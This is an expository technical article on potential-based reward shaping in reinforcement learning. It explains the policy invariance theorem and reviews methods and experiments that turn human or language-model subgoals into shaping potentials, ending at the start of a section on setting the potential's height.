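# Turning human judgements of intermediate states into potentials for reward shaping

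## Rewards, potentials and what people can say about states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. When rewards are rare, the agent learns slowly. A common remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds further rewards that guide the agent toward the goal. These additional rewards can be based on human judgement. People can often name situations that a good strategy passes through, or say which of two situations is closer to the goal, even if they couldn't write down a good strategy or carry one out. Potential-based reward shaping can turn such judgements into numbers, and those numbers into rewards, without changing which behaviour is best for the task.

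Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The task reward is the reward that defines the task, as opposed to any reward a designer adds to speed up learning.

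A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Policies are compared by their expected total discounted reward. A reward counts in full on the first step, is multiplied by γ on the second and by γ² on the third, so when γ is below 1, the same reward is worth more if it comes sooner. The value function of a policy, V(s), is the expected discounted total from state s onward. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest attainable value in every state, and V∗ and Q∗ are the value functions of such a policy.

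We will use one small example throughout. An agent has to find its way out of a building. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for every other step, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. One route takes 20 steps and passes through two doorways, at steps 7 and 14. Another takes 19 steps, passes through neither doorway, and separates from the longer route at the first step. The value from the start is 0.99¹⁸, or 0.8345, by the shorter route and 0.99¹⁹, or 0.8262, by the longer one, so the shorter route is optimal by 0.0083. Suppose a person notices the doorways and marks them as subgoals, meaning states the agent should reach on the way to the goal. This advice is useful, since an agent that follows it loses only 1 percent of the optimal value, but it is wrong, because the optimal route passes through neither doorway.

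The task reward in this building is sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. An agent that picks at random among four moves would follow the exact 19-step route about once in 275 billion attempts. It will reach the exit by longer routes far more often, but until it first does, every experience carries the same reward, so the agent has no basis for preferring one action to another. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot arm that registers success only after a whole sequence of reaching, grasping and placing. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that use large language models to navigate websites. The hard part for them is credit assignment, which means working out which of many earlier actions deserve credit for the final result.

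### Why freely added rewards go wrong

Rewarding an agent for progress can fail if the agent can earn the same reward repeatedly. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016) reproduces their account in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent earned reward on the part of each circle that headed toward the goal and lost none on the rest, so it could keep collecting reward by circling.

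Klassen illustrates the fault with a line of four states with a goal at the end. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. A designer then adds 3 for every step toward the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it moves forward and back. By repeating this enough times, it can collect more than any reward the goal could give.

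A bonus that the agent can collect only once rules out this kind of farming, but it can still change which route is best. Suppose the designer of the building pays a single bonus of 0.1 at each doorway. Discounted to the start, the two bonuses on the longer route add 0.1 × 0.99⁶ + 0.1 × 0.99¹³, or about 0.182, to its value. That route is now worth 1.008 against 0.8345 for the shorter one, so an agent that learns perfectly will always take the longer route. Any bonus above 0.0046 per doorway reverses the order of the two routes, because their original values were so close.

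*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards that language models write for sparse-reward tasks, gives the same warning about milestones. The agent can't collect a one-time bonus repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which trajectories it prefers. Bonuses on every step are more directly harmful because they can favour long trajectories or a delayed ending.

### The potential and the invariance theorem

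What the bicycle agent lacked was a charge for losing ground. A potential Φ supplies one. It is a function that gives each state a number meant to say how promising that state is, and the shaping reward F for a step from s to s' is the discounted change in that number:

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The agent trains on the task reward plus F, but the designer still judges the result by the task reward alone. In Klassen's line of states, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 reproduce the bonus of 3 for a step forward and add a penalty of 3 for a step back. The total reward is 2 for a step forward and −4 for a step back. The two steps together give −2, the same as under the task reward alone.

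The general argument is a sum in which neighbouring terms cancel. Let the agent pass through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. Discounting each shaping reward by the step on which it arrives gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) tends to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This value depends only on where the agent starts, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount and preserves their ranking.

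The doorways show how a potential differs from a bonus. If the first doorway has a potential of 0.1 and every other state has zero, entering the doorway at step 7 adds 0.99 × 0.1 to the reward, and leaving it at step 8 subtracts 0.1. Discounted to the start, each amount is 0.1 × 0.99⁷, or 0.0932, so the two cancel and the 19-step route keeps its lead of 0.0083.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from the shaping, though Bahrpeyma points out that single steps within a cycle can still earn large shaping rewards. With discounting, a loop of n steps that begins and ends in s has a shaping total of −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s), which is a small loss where the potential is positive and a small gain where it is negative. Later shaping rewards offset this difference. Without the loop, the agent would receive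 a total of −Φ(s) from s onward. After the loop, it receives γⁿ times that amount, and the two parts again sum to −Φ(s), so no policy can increase its total shaping reward by looping.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the result that bears the name policy invariance. For a continuing task with γ below 1 and a fixed potential, a policy is optimal under the task reward plus F if and only if it is optimal under the task reward alone. Klassen's version of the proof avoids trajectories altogether and uses the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the value of the states it leads to:

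Q∗(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q∗(s', a')]

Here E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a' available in s'. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s') inside the brackets, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, whose solution is Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s). In any given state, the same Φ(s) is subtracted from the value of every action, so the best action does not change.

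This argument doesn't require Φ to be a good guide. The optimal policies are the same whether the potential comes from a careful engineer, a careless volunteer or a random number generator. The same subtraction works for the value of any policy, including the best one. Klassen concludes that shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, which matters because real learners generally stop short of the optimum. Tasks that end, like the escape from the building, also need a condition on the terminal potential, which is the potential of the state where an episode stops. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states this condition as a potential of zero in every terminal state.

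Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any change to the reward that lacks the potential form may produce suboptimal policies, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* add that this half of the theorem rests on an assumption about the transition dynamics, which Jenner and colleagues later weakened. A doorway bonus that lacks the potential form may still be safe in some buildings, but a designer who knows nothing about the layout needs the potential form to ensure that an added reward is safe in all of them.

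### The ideal potential

A theorem that holds for every potential gives no help in choosing one. For that, the natural starting point is V∗. Suppose that Φ(s) = V∗(s). The shaped reward for a step is then the task reward plus γV∗(s') − V∗(s), and its average for an action a is Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s). This is zero if the action is optimal and negative if it is not. (Where chance plays a part, a single lucky or unlucky step can differ from the average.)

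In the building, every shaped reward along the 19-step route is zero, including the last. One step before the exit, V∗ is 1, the exit gives a reward of 1, and the terminal potential is 0, so the shaped reward is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the agent instead takes its first step toward the doorways, it is still 19 steps from the exit. V∗ is therefore still 0.8345, and the shaped reward is 0.99 × 0.8345 − 0.8345, or −0.0083. The agent receives the whole penalty for the longer route at the step where it makes the mistake, and no further penalty if it makes no further errors. With V∗ as the potential, an agent can simply pick the action with the highest immediate shaped reward, so it doesn't need to look ahead and credit assignment is no longer a problem.

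Anyone who already had V∗ would have little left to learn, but it is useful as a standard to approximate. Ng and colleagues gave methods for building potentials from distances and from subgoals. Klassen describes a distance-based potential for a square grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8, going in a random direction otherwise. A step toward the goal makes roughly 0.8 units of progress, so the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 estimates the number of steps remaining, and minus that number estimates V∗. The calculation is simple, but it depends on the designer knowing how the grid works.

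For most tasks, a good potential is hard to obtain. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) studies programs that write mathematical proofs, which the software Lean then checks. It defines a potential based on the true value of each partial proof, but because nobody knows that value, it treats the potential as a normative model of a good signal. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* goes further and gives up strict invariance to get a signal that the agent can learn from.

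### Shaping as a first guess about value

How much good a potential does, and how much harm, depends on what it does to the process of learning. Wiewiora gave an unusually exact answer for one class of learners. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step it computes an error,

r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward just received, and moves the entry a fraction of the way toward removing that error. Wiewiora considered two such learners with the same sequence of experiences. One starts from some table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward F at every step. The other never receives F, but it starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

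Both learners make the same corrections at every step. The first learner's error includes γΦ(s') − Φ(s) because F adds it to the reward. The second learner's error includes −Φ(s) because its entry for the current state and action starts higher by Φ(s). It also includes γΦ(s') because the entries for all actions in s' start higher by Φ(s'), which raises their maximum by the same amount. If the two tables have changed by equal amounts so far, their next errors are equal, so by induction all their corrections are equal. The second table's entries therefore stay higher by Φ(s) throughout.

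For these learners, potential-based shaping therefore amounts to filling the table with a guess about value before learning starts. If the guess is V∗, the entries for both first moves in the building start at 0.8345. After the agent steps toward the doorways, one full correction lowers the entry for that move to its true value, 0.8262, and the agent never needs to try that move again. The agent also corrects a bad guess, but only by gathering experience.

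Wiewiora cites earlier work on goal-directed tasks in which an agent whose table starts below the true values may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. In deterministic environments, an agent whose table starts too high needs only polynomial time. He concludes that a designer must take care to avoid a potential that slows learning. Bahrpeyma's review of the field shows that theory establishes when the shaped task has the same solutions as the original, but offers much less on when it is easier to solve.

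The equivalence has limits that matter for any modern system. Wiewiora proved it for learners that store a separate entry for each state and action, and extended it to related algorithms such as Sarsa, the family of methods that the bicycle agent used. The two learners also behave alike only if adding the same constant to every entry in a state leaves the probability of each action unchanged. Choosing the action with the highest entry meets this condition, and so do the two most common ways of exploring: ε-greedy choice, which takes a random action now and then, and Boltzmann choice, which gives actions with higher entries a higher probability.

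When a neural network estimates Q, a correction in one state shifts the estimates in many others, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the equivalence in that case. Wiewiora himself thought shaping might still have an advantage in continuous state spaces, but he left the question open. The potential can be any function of the state, including one that the learner's own representation is too coarse to express.

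### What people can say about a state

Since V∗ is out of reach, asking a person who knows the building is an attractive substitute, but that person does not know V∗ either. The true value is 0.886 in the first doorway, with 13 steps to go, and 0.951 in the second, with 6 to go, and nobody would give those figures unprompted. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) use subgoals to address this problem. They argue that people find subgoals more intuitive than appropriate potentials because a person need only think of a few states on a good path.

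The simplest judgement is a mark on a state, as with the two doorways. Researchers differ on what such a mark means. Okudo and Yamada define a subgoal as the goal of one of the sub-tasks into which a person divides the whole task, and they expect it to lie on an optimal path. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Shen, 2018) defines subgoals more strictly, as states that practically every expert trajectory passes through, such as the exit between two rooms when the goal is in the other room. Neither definition fits the doorways in the example, because the best route avoids them. But a person marking them can't know that without first solving the task, so a method that relies on human marks has to allow for some that don't meet the definition.

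Marked subgoals are more informative when they are ordered. A subgoal series is a set of subgoals with an order between them. The order is total if it ranks every pair, as when the agent must pass the first doorway before the second. It is partial if some pairs have no fixed sequence. For example, a robot may need both a key and a torch before it opens a door, but can pick them up in either order. Okudo and Yamada treat movement along the series as one-way, since the agent has to achieve each subgoal only once.

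A progress rating gives a state a number or a stage label according to how much of the task is done there. A person might call the first doorway "a third of the way" and the second "two thirds". Ratings can cover any state, including states on no sensible route, and they look more like a potential than marks do. However, raters use their own scales. "A third of the way" may refer to distance, time, or how much of the difficulty is over, and none of these is the discounted value of the exit.

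In a state comparison, a person says which of two states is closer to the goal, without rating either on a scale. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) is the model case. People using its interface answer this question, and a learning algorithm fits an estimated distance to their answers, so that the state a person calls closer gets the smaller number. The method uses these distances to choose promising states from which to start exploring, not as shaping reward, though the answers could serve either purpose. The answers show which state is closer but not by how much, which is a problem for anyone who needs to set the size of the reward.

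All these judgements suit a potential because they are about states, regardless of how the agent reached them. In the invariance proof, Φ(s) does not affect which action is best in s because it is the same for every action available there. Other kinds of human input lack this property or require more from the person giving them.

In a demonstration, the person performs a whole trajectory or policy, and a method such as inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from it. This shows the agent how to act as well as where to go, but the demonstrator must be able to do the task. Okudo and Yamada point out that in robotics this requires skill in handling the robot. Action advice is narrower, because the person only names the action to take in a given state. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora et al., 2003) extended shaping to functions of states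 and actions to allow such advice. Because the advice distinguishes between actions in the same state, the offset no longer cancels, and preserving the optimal policy requires an extra mechanism. According to Bahrpeyma, the advice is sound only if it modifies the choice of action rather than the reward.

Praise and blame are responses to behaviour. In the TAMER framework, a trainer watches the agent act and gives positive or negative feedback while it learns. This feedback depends on what the agent is doing at the time, whereas a state that a person has marked, such as a doorway, stays marked whether or not the agent ever goes near it. People can also compare stretches of behaviour. In *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, crowdworkers watch two video clips and choose the one that is more helpful for achieving the agent's goal, or call them equal. Crowdworkers may prefer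 a clip because the agent moved well in it, even if the agent ended further from the goal than in the other clip, so their choices do not translate directly into a ranking of states.

Finally, the same marked states can be used in a different method, which splits the task into separately learned skills. One version uses options. An option consists of a policy for a sub-task, the states where it may start and a condition for stopping, which the subgoal supplies. In a similar method by Pan and Shen, a person demonstrates the whole task once or twice and marks the subgoals. The agent then tries to reach them in sequence, and the person demonstrates again only the parts where it fails. On their path-planning tasks, this took a fraction of the demonstrations that a standard method needed.

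The saving has a drawback when the marks are wrong. An agent that must reach both doorways in turn will need 20 steps even if it learns each leg perfectly, and more practice on the legs will not uncover the 19-step route. If the designer turns the same two marks into a potential, the agent remains free to ignore them, and the 19-step route is still worth 0.0083 more than the 20-step one.

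## Potentials that count achieved subgoals

Marking two doorways as subgoals does not determine the potential of each state in the building. A simple method is to count the subgoals the agent has achieved in order and assign a higher potential to a higher count. Ng, Harada and Russell tried this in the paper that contains the invariance theorem. Later researchers have mainly changed where the subgoals come from and how much each one adds to the potential.

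### Flags in a fixed order

Klassen describes the task that Ng and colleagues used. An agent on a grid has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. As in their distance-based example, each step costs 1 and moves sometimes fail. There is no discounting. The state includes the flags the agent has picked up as well as its position, so the same square can have different potentials at different stages of the task. The potential is

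Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t

where n is the number of subgoals the agent has achieved and t is an estimate of the number of steps it takes to reach the goal. The formula treats the task as five legs of equal length, four ending at a flag and one at the goal. An agent that has finished n legs is on average about halfway through the next, so 5 − n − 0.5 legs remain. Dividing by 5 and multiplying by t turns those legs into steps. Minus the number of steps is again the estimate of V∗.

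Suppose t is 40. The potential starts at −36, rises to −28, −20, −12 and −4 as the agent picks up the flags, and ends at 0. With no discounting, each flag earns a shaping reward of 8, the goal earns 4, and the steps in between earn nothing. The reward of 8 for each flag equals the number of steps that one leg should take.

Ng and colleagues compared learning without shaping, learning with this potential, and learning with a more finely tuned estimate, Φ₁. Klassen concludes from the experiments that potentials can help designers find useful shaping functions in practice. But the task was well suited to counting subgoals, because it required picking up the flags in order. The designer could misjudge the length of the legs, but not the subgoals or their order.

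### Using the steps of a plan

*Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes and Kudenko, 2008) uses a planning program to work out the order of subgoals when the task doesn't fix it. Its agent collects six flags in a maze of 13 by 18 cells, divided into five rooms and two halls. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, where it receives a reward proportional to the number of flags it brings. The agent can easily settle for a short trip with one flag and never discover a longer trip with a larger reward.

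In this method, a person describes the maze instead of marking subgoals. The description lists which rooms connect, which room holds each flag, and what the actions "move" and "take" require and change. It uses STRIPS, a standard notation for planning problems. The planner then searches for a sequence of actions that collects every flag. For this maze it found a plan of 16 steps, which starts with two moves to room C, picks up flag C at the third step, and ends by picking up flag D. The potential of a state is the number of its step in the plan:

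Φ(s) = step(f_abs(s))

Here f_abs replaces the agent's exact position with the room it is in and keeps the list of flags it has collected. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, so going from step 6 to step 7 of the plan earns 0.99 × 7 − 6, or 0.93.

Many states do not appear in the plan. If they had a potential of zero, an agent at step 6 would lose 6 by leaving the plan. If the plan relied on a door that didn't exist, the agent might then never leave the room where it was stuck. Grzes and Kudenko therefore give a state outside the plan the potential of the last plan step the agent reached, or the highest such potential if the agent can arrive there from several levels. The agent then loses no more by leaving the plan than by waiting.

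They tested this potential with SARSA, which learns only from the steps the agent takes, and DynaQ, which also builds a model of the maze and learns from simulated steps in it. In all ten runs without shaping, SARSA collected only flag D and went straight to the goal. With the plan as its potential, it learned to collect all six flags in some runs.

A potential equal to the number of flags collected, in any order, did not achieve this in any run. It encourages the agent to go to the nearest flag, which Grzes and Kudenko compare to solving the travelling salesman problem by always visiting the closest town. The two potentials reward the same six flags, so the result is evidence that the order of the subgoals can matter as much as the subgoals themselves. The sum of the two potentials also let SARSA collect all six flags in some runs.

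Grzes and Kudenko also calculated a value for each of the 448 combinations of room and collected flags, and used these values as a potential. This potential is more informative than the plan because it points toward the goal from every combination, while the plan covers only one path. But SARSA did worse with it than with the plan or with less informed methods. In one run, the agent entered 202 of the combinations, compared with 106 with the plan. They suggest that so many paths looked promising that the agent tried each long one too rarely to learn it, and ended up mostly making the short trip with one flag.

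The values did not reflect distances within rooms, and Grzes and Kudenko scaled them so that neighbouring combinations differed by 1, so this was not a test of V∗ as a potential. The result is still encouraging for human subgoals. A subgoal series also describes a single path, so a person may not need to judge the whole state space to help an agent learn.

The effect of shaping also depended on the learner. DynaQ collected an average of 5.4 flags without any shaping, and all six in every run with plan-based shaping. Shaping made DynaQ learn faster, but SARSA needed it to find the long trip at all.

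Grzes and Kudenko also tested four kinds of error in the plan:

- **A plan that is too long.** They added a door between rooms E and B that the planner didn't know about. This caused little trouble. An agent that found the door jumped from step 6 to step 9 and earned 0.99 × 9 − 6, or 2.91, at once.
- **A plan with an impossible step.** The plan relied on a door between the same two rooms, but the door did not exist. SARSA failed badly, while DynaQ came close to the optimum.
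- **A missing flag.** The planner did not know about flag B. Only DynaQ with the plan-based potential did better than the flawed plan.
- **A wasteful order.** The plan collected every flag but travelled further than necessary. Only DynaQ with the combined potential improved on it.

An agent with a flawed plan therefore often learned to do about as well as the plan and no better. Grzes and Kudenko consider this satisfactory in many cases, because designers often want an acceptable policy in a reasonable time rather than the best one. The same reasoning could apply to the doorways in the building.

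### Counting the subgoals that people mark

Okudo and Yamada take their subgoals directly from people. They use the potential

Φ(h) = η × c(h)

where h is the history of states the agent has visited, c(h) is the number of subgoals it has achieved in order, and η is the height. We call this a counting potential. It rises by η at each subgoal and stays at the new level. The function needs the history because the agent's position alone does not show which subgoals it has already achieved.

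Take a discount factor of 0.99 and a height of 100, which are the values Okudo and Yamada used in one of their tasks. The agent receives no shaping reward until it reaches the first subgoal. The rewards are then as follows:

| Event | Calculation | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the first subgoal | 0.99 × 100 − 0 | +99 |
| Each step after that | 0.99 × 100 − 100 | −1 |
| Reaching the second subgoal | 0.99 × 200 − 100 | +98 |
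| Each step after that | 0.99 × 200 − 200 | −2 |

The small penalties come from discounting. V∗ rises a little with every good step, which offsets them. A counting potential is flat between subgoals, so every step there gets the same penalty, whether or not it brings the agent closer to the next subgoal.

The agent therefore still has to find each subgoal by trial and error, but each search is much shorter. An agent moving at random would follow the exact 7-step route to the first doorway about once in 16,000 attempts, and the whole 20-step route about once in a trillion. With a counting potential, the agent can start learning from its first visit to a doorway, long before it finds the exit.

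The potential makes the 20-step route through the doorways easier to discover, but it doesn't help the agent find the better 19-step route. With a height of 0.1, the agent earns 0.099 at the first doorway and 0.098 at the second, then loses 0.2 at the exit, where the terminal potential is zero. After discounting, all the shaping rewards on this route add up to zero. The 19-step route passes through no subgoals, so it has no shaping rewards.

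### Why a spike is a poor guide

A more obvious way to use subgoals is to give each one a high potential and every other state a potential of zero. Okudo and Yamada call this the naive method, and we call it a spike potential. If each subgoal has a potential of 100, the agent receives 99 when it arrives at a subgoal and −100 when it leaves. The two cancel after discounting, as they did for the single doorway with a potential of 0.1.

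The signals along the way are still misleading. The agent loses 100 in reward when it leaves a subgoal, even in the right direction. It loses only 1 if it stays, which it can often do in a doorway by walking into the wall. Early in learning, the signals encourage the agent to approach the subgoal and then stay there.

The agent also gets no lasting credit for reaching the subgoal, because the potential returns to zero one step later. By Wiewiora's equivalence for table-based learners, a spike is the same as an initial guess that the subgoal is valuable but the states beyond it are worth no more than the states before it. This guess is wrong about the states beyond the subgoal, where the agent most needs guidance.

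### Okudo and Yamada's experiments

Okudo and Yamada tested both potentials on three tasks. They compared a counting potential with human subgoals, a counting potential with random subgoals, a spike potential with human subgoals, and the same learning algorithm without shaping. Within each task, all shaped methods used the same height.

Okudo and Yamada recruited ten people aged 23 to 60 for the two navigation tasks, half of them graduate students in computer science. Each person used a web page to mark two ordered subgoals for each task. The number was fixed at two because the best route in the first task passes through two hallways. This gave the participants some help, since they didn't have to decide how many subgoals the task needed.

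The first task, four-rooms, is a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal, and about a third of its moves fail and become random. It learned with SARSA for 1,000 episodes of at most 1,000 steps each. In the second task, pinball, the agent pushes a ball around obstacles to a target worth 10,000. Position and velocity are continuous, so a subgoal was a circle the same size as the target, and the ball could enter it at any speed. The agent learned with an actor-critic method, which adjusts a policy directly using an estimated value function.

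The third task was pick-and-place, in which a robot arm has to grasp a box and move it to a target position. Marking a state on a screen would have been difficult here, so five people without a background in computer science described the subgoals in writing. They watched a video of the robot failing and then explained how to do the task. In a trial version of the study, some people said they didn't know how to teach a robot, so the instructions asked participants to teach it as they would teach their own child. They could name as many subgoals as they liked, but all five gave the same two, reaching a position where the robot could grasp the box and then grasping it. The robot learned with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions.

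Okudo and Yamada measured how long each method took to reach various levels of performance. The table below shows the average for one of these levels in each task, where lower is better.

| Measure | Counting, human subgoals | Counting, random subgoals | No shaping | Spike, human subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-rooms: episodes to reach 50 steps | 35.9 | 37.7 | 53.9 | 376 |
| Pinball: episodes to reach 1,000 steps | 63.7 | 72.4 | 101 | 92.0 |
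| Pick-and-place: epochs to reach 60% success | 75.1 | 175 | 110 | 189 |

**Four-rooms.** The spike potential was significantly slower than each of the other methods, and no other difference was significant. It averaged 376 episodes with a standard deviation of 444, which would be consistent with about a third of the runs never reaching the threshold and the rest reaching it early.

The difference between 35.9 and 53.9 was not significant, even though the standard deviations for those two methods were only 11.7 and 17.8. This is probably because Okudo and Yamada used an analysis of variance, which normally pools the variation of all the methods. The very large spread of the spike potential would then hide smaller differences between the others. A direct comparison of human subgoals with no shaping, treating every run as independent, gives a difference of about ten standard errors. But the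 runs were not fully independent, because all 1,000 runs with human subgoals used the choices of the same ten people. The benefit over no shaping is probably real, though the published test does not establish it.

The same argument is much weaker for human subgoals over random ones. The two averages differ by only 1.8 episodes, and agents with random subgoals reached 100 steps slightly sooner. After training, agents with either kind of subgoal needed an average of 19.1 steps to reach the goal.

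In Pinball, human and random subgoals reached 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 steps significantly faster than no shaping. Human subgoals also beat the spike potential at these levels. No differences were significant at 500 steps, and human subgoals were not significantly better than random ones at any level. The spike potential was slightly faster than no shaping on average, but not significantly, so it does not always harm learning as much as it did in four-rooms.

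The paper contradicts itself about performance at the end of training in this task. The results section reports no significant differences between the methods, while the discussion reports that human subgoals were significantly better than random ones.

**Pick-and-place.** Agents reached 60 percent success significantly faster with human subgoals than with random subgoals or the spike potential, but not significantly faster than with no shaping. No differences were significant at 20, 40 or 80 percent. Each method had only ten runs, and results varied widely between runs, so the experiment could have missed a real benefit.

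In the robot task, learning with random subgoals was slower on average than learning without shaping, which suggests that bad subgoals can delay learning. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Okudo and Yamada appear to have used only one pair of random subgoals for the robot. In each of the other tasks, they used 20 random subgoals to match the 20 that people had marked.

According to the abstract, the proposed method "outperformed all other methods in learning efficiency". This fairly describes most of the averages, but the significance tests support a narrower claim. Human subgoals significantly beat no shaping only in pinball, and significantly beat random subgoals only in pick-and-place, at one level out of four.

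### Why random subgoals did so well

Okudo and Yamada attribute the success of random subgoals to the layout of the tasks. About 65 percent of the random states in four-rooms lay on an optimal path, so a random choice was often a good one. The share was about 20 percent in pinball and zero in pick-and-place. This broadly fits the results, since random subgoals did nearly as well as human ones in the navigation tasks and much worse in the robot task.

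The explanation is less convincing for pinball. If only one random state in five is on an optimal path, about two thirds of random pairs should contain no such state. Yet random subgoals significantly beat no shaping at three of the four levels. A counting potential may therefore help for reasons that have little to do with where the subgoals are.

The small penalty on every step after a subgoal may encourage the agent to explore, because an action that has been penalised looks slightly worse than the ones the agent has not tried. Okudo and Yamada did not include a comparison that could separate this effect from the guidance that subgoals provide. A simple test would be to give another group of agents the same penalties without any subgoals.

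If a large part of the benefit comes from the form of the potential, the four-rooms and pinball results are weak evidence of how well people choose subgoals. Pick-and-place is a better test because useful states are rare there, so randomly chosen subgoals are unlikely to include them. It is also the task where demonstrations are hardest to give, which is the situation Okudo and Yamada had in mind. They acknowledge, though, that they did not measure whether people find it easier to name subgoals than to demonstrate a task.

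### Subgoals from a language model

A language model can also supply the ordered subgoals. *STO-RL* (Gu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses one for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. The method calculates the shaping rewards for every recorded step and adds them to the data before training. Because the agent cannot try new actions, shaping can only help it work out which recorded actions were useful, not discover the goal.

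Gu and colleagues gave the language model a map of the task showing the start, the goal and the walls. They asked it to divide the task into ordered sub-tasks and assign every open cell to exactly one of them. Each state therefore has a stage number k, from 1 to the final stage K. In their version of four-rooms, stage 1 was the starting room, stage 3 was the room with the goal, and stage 2 was everything in between. Stage 2 included the rooms on both sides, so the potential did not favour either route. In a task where the agent walks along a cliff, however, the model broke the instructions by putting one cell in two stages.

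The potential depends on both the stage and the time:

Φ(s, t) = −(t/T) × (1/k)

Here t is the number of steps so far and T is the maximum length of an episode. The potential starts at zero and falls as time passes, but more slowly in later stages. Suppose T is 100, the discount factor is 0.991, and the agent has spent 20 steps in stage 1. Its potential is −0.2. If it stays in stage 1 for another step, the shaping reward is −0.008. If it moves to stage 2, the shaping reward is 0.096.

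A counting potential gives almost the same reward for every subgoal, but this one gives less for later stages. At the same point in time, moving from stage 2 to stage 3 would earn only 0.031. The agent also gets more reward for moving to the next stage late than for moving early, but only because it has already lost more reward while waiting.

Gu and colleagues prove that every step without progress has a negative shaping reward if the discount factor is above (T − 1)/T. They also show what happens over a whole trajectory. For one that reaches the goal in L steps, the shaping rewards add up to

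−γᴸ × L/(T × K)

All successful trajectories of the same length therefore receive the same total, and longer ones receive less. The total depends on length because the terminal potential is nonzero, whereas the usual condition for episodic tasks is that it be zero.

The method was tested against three others on four tasks, and the results were mixed in a way that the averages make easy to see. In the two simple grid tasks, every method found the shortest route in every trial, and STO-RL needed fewer rounds of training to get there. The other two tasks involved moving a ball through a maze:

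| Method | Success in the small maze | Success in the medium maze |
|---|---|---|
| STO-RL | 68% | 55% |
| Implicit Q-learning, without shaping | 24% | 17% |
| Imitation with the same subgoals | 21% | 58% |
| Hierarchical Q-learning | 47% | 38% |

The comparison with implicit Q-learning is the fairest test of the shaping, because STO-RL trains the same algorithm on the same data and changes only the rewards. Success rose by 44 percentage points in the small maze and 38 in the medium one. But the abstract's claim that STO-RL consistently outperforms the other methods is too strong. In the medium maze, imitation with the same subgoals succeeded 3 percentage points more often, although its trajectories were longer on average (407 steps against 381). With 100 trials per method, that difference in success could easily be chance.

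The medium maze also shows that the potential can favour the right move despite a bad subgoal. Gu and colleagues print a list in which ChatGPT 5.0 made the upper-right corner stage 3, although that corner is a dead end and the shortest route goes directly from stage 2 to stage 4. This breaks their assumption that every successful trajectory passes through all the stages in order. However, going from stage 2 to stage 4 still earns more than entering the dead end, and an agent that enters it loses potential when it comes back out. The overlong plan in Grzes and Kudenko's maze similarly did little harm because the agent could skip ahead.

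Gu and colleagues repeated the medium maze with lists from three other language models: Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max. DeepSeek-R1's list also included a dead end. They report competitive success rates with all four lists and conclude that the method tolerates imperfect subgoals. However, all four lists had the stages in largely the right order, so the experiment tests only mild errors. Gu and colleagues also note that STO-RL cannot correct a wrong subgoal.

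None of these experiments used subgoals from people, and none compared the new potential with a counting potential. A language model with a complete map can evidently produce stages that help an agent learn from recorded data, but it remains untested whether a person looking at the same map would produce better ones.

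## Setting the height of the potential

A person who marks the two doorways says where the potential should rise, but not by how much. For this building, the amounts can be taken from V∗, which is about 0.835 at the start, 0.886 at the first doorway and 0.951 at the second. The potential should therefore rise by 0.052 on the way to the first doorway and by 0.065 on the way to the second.

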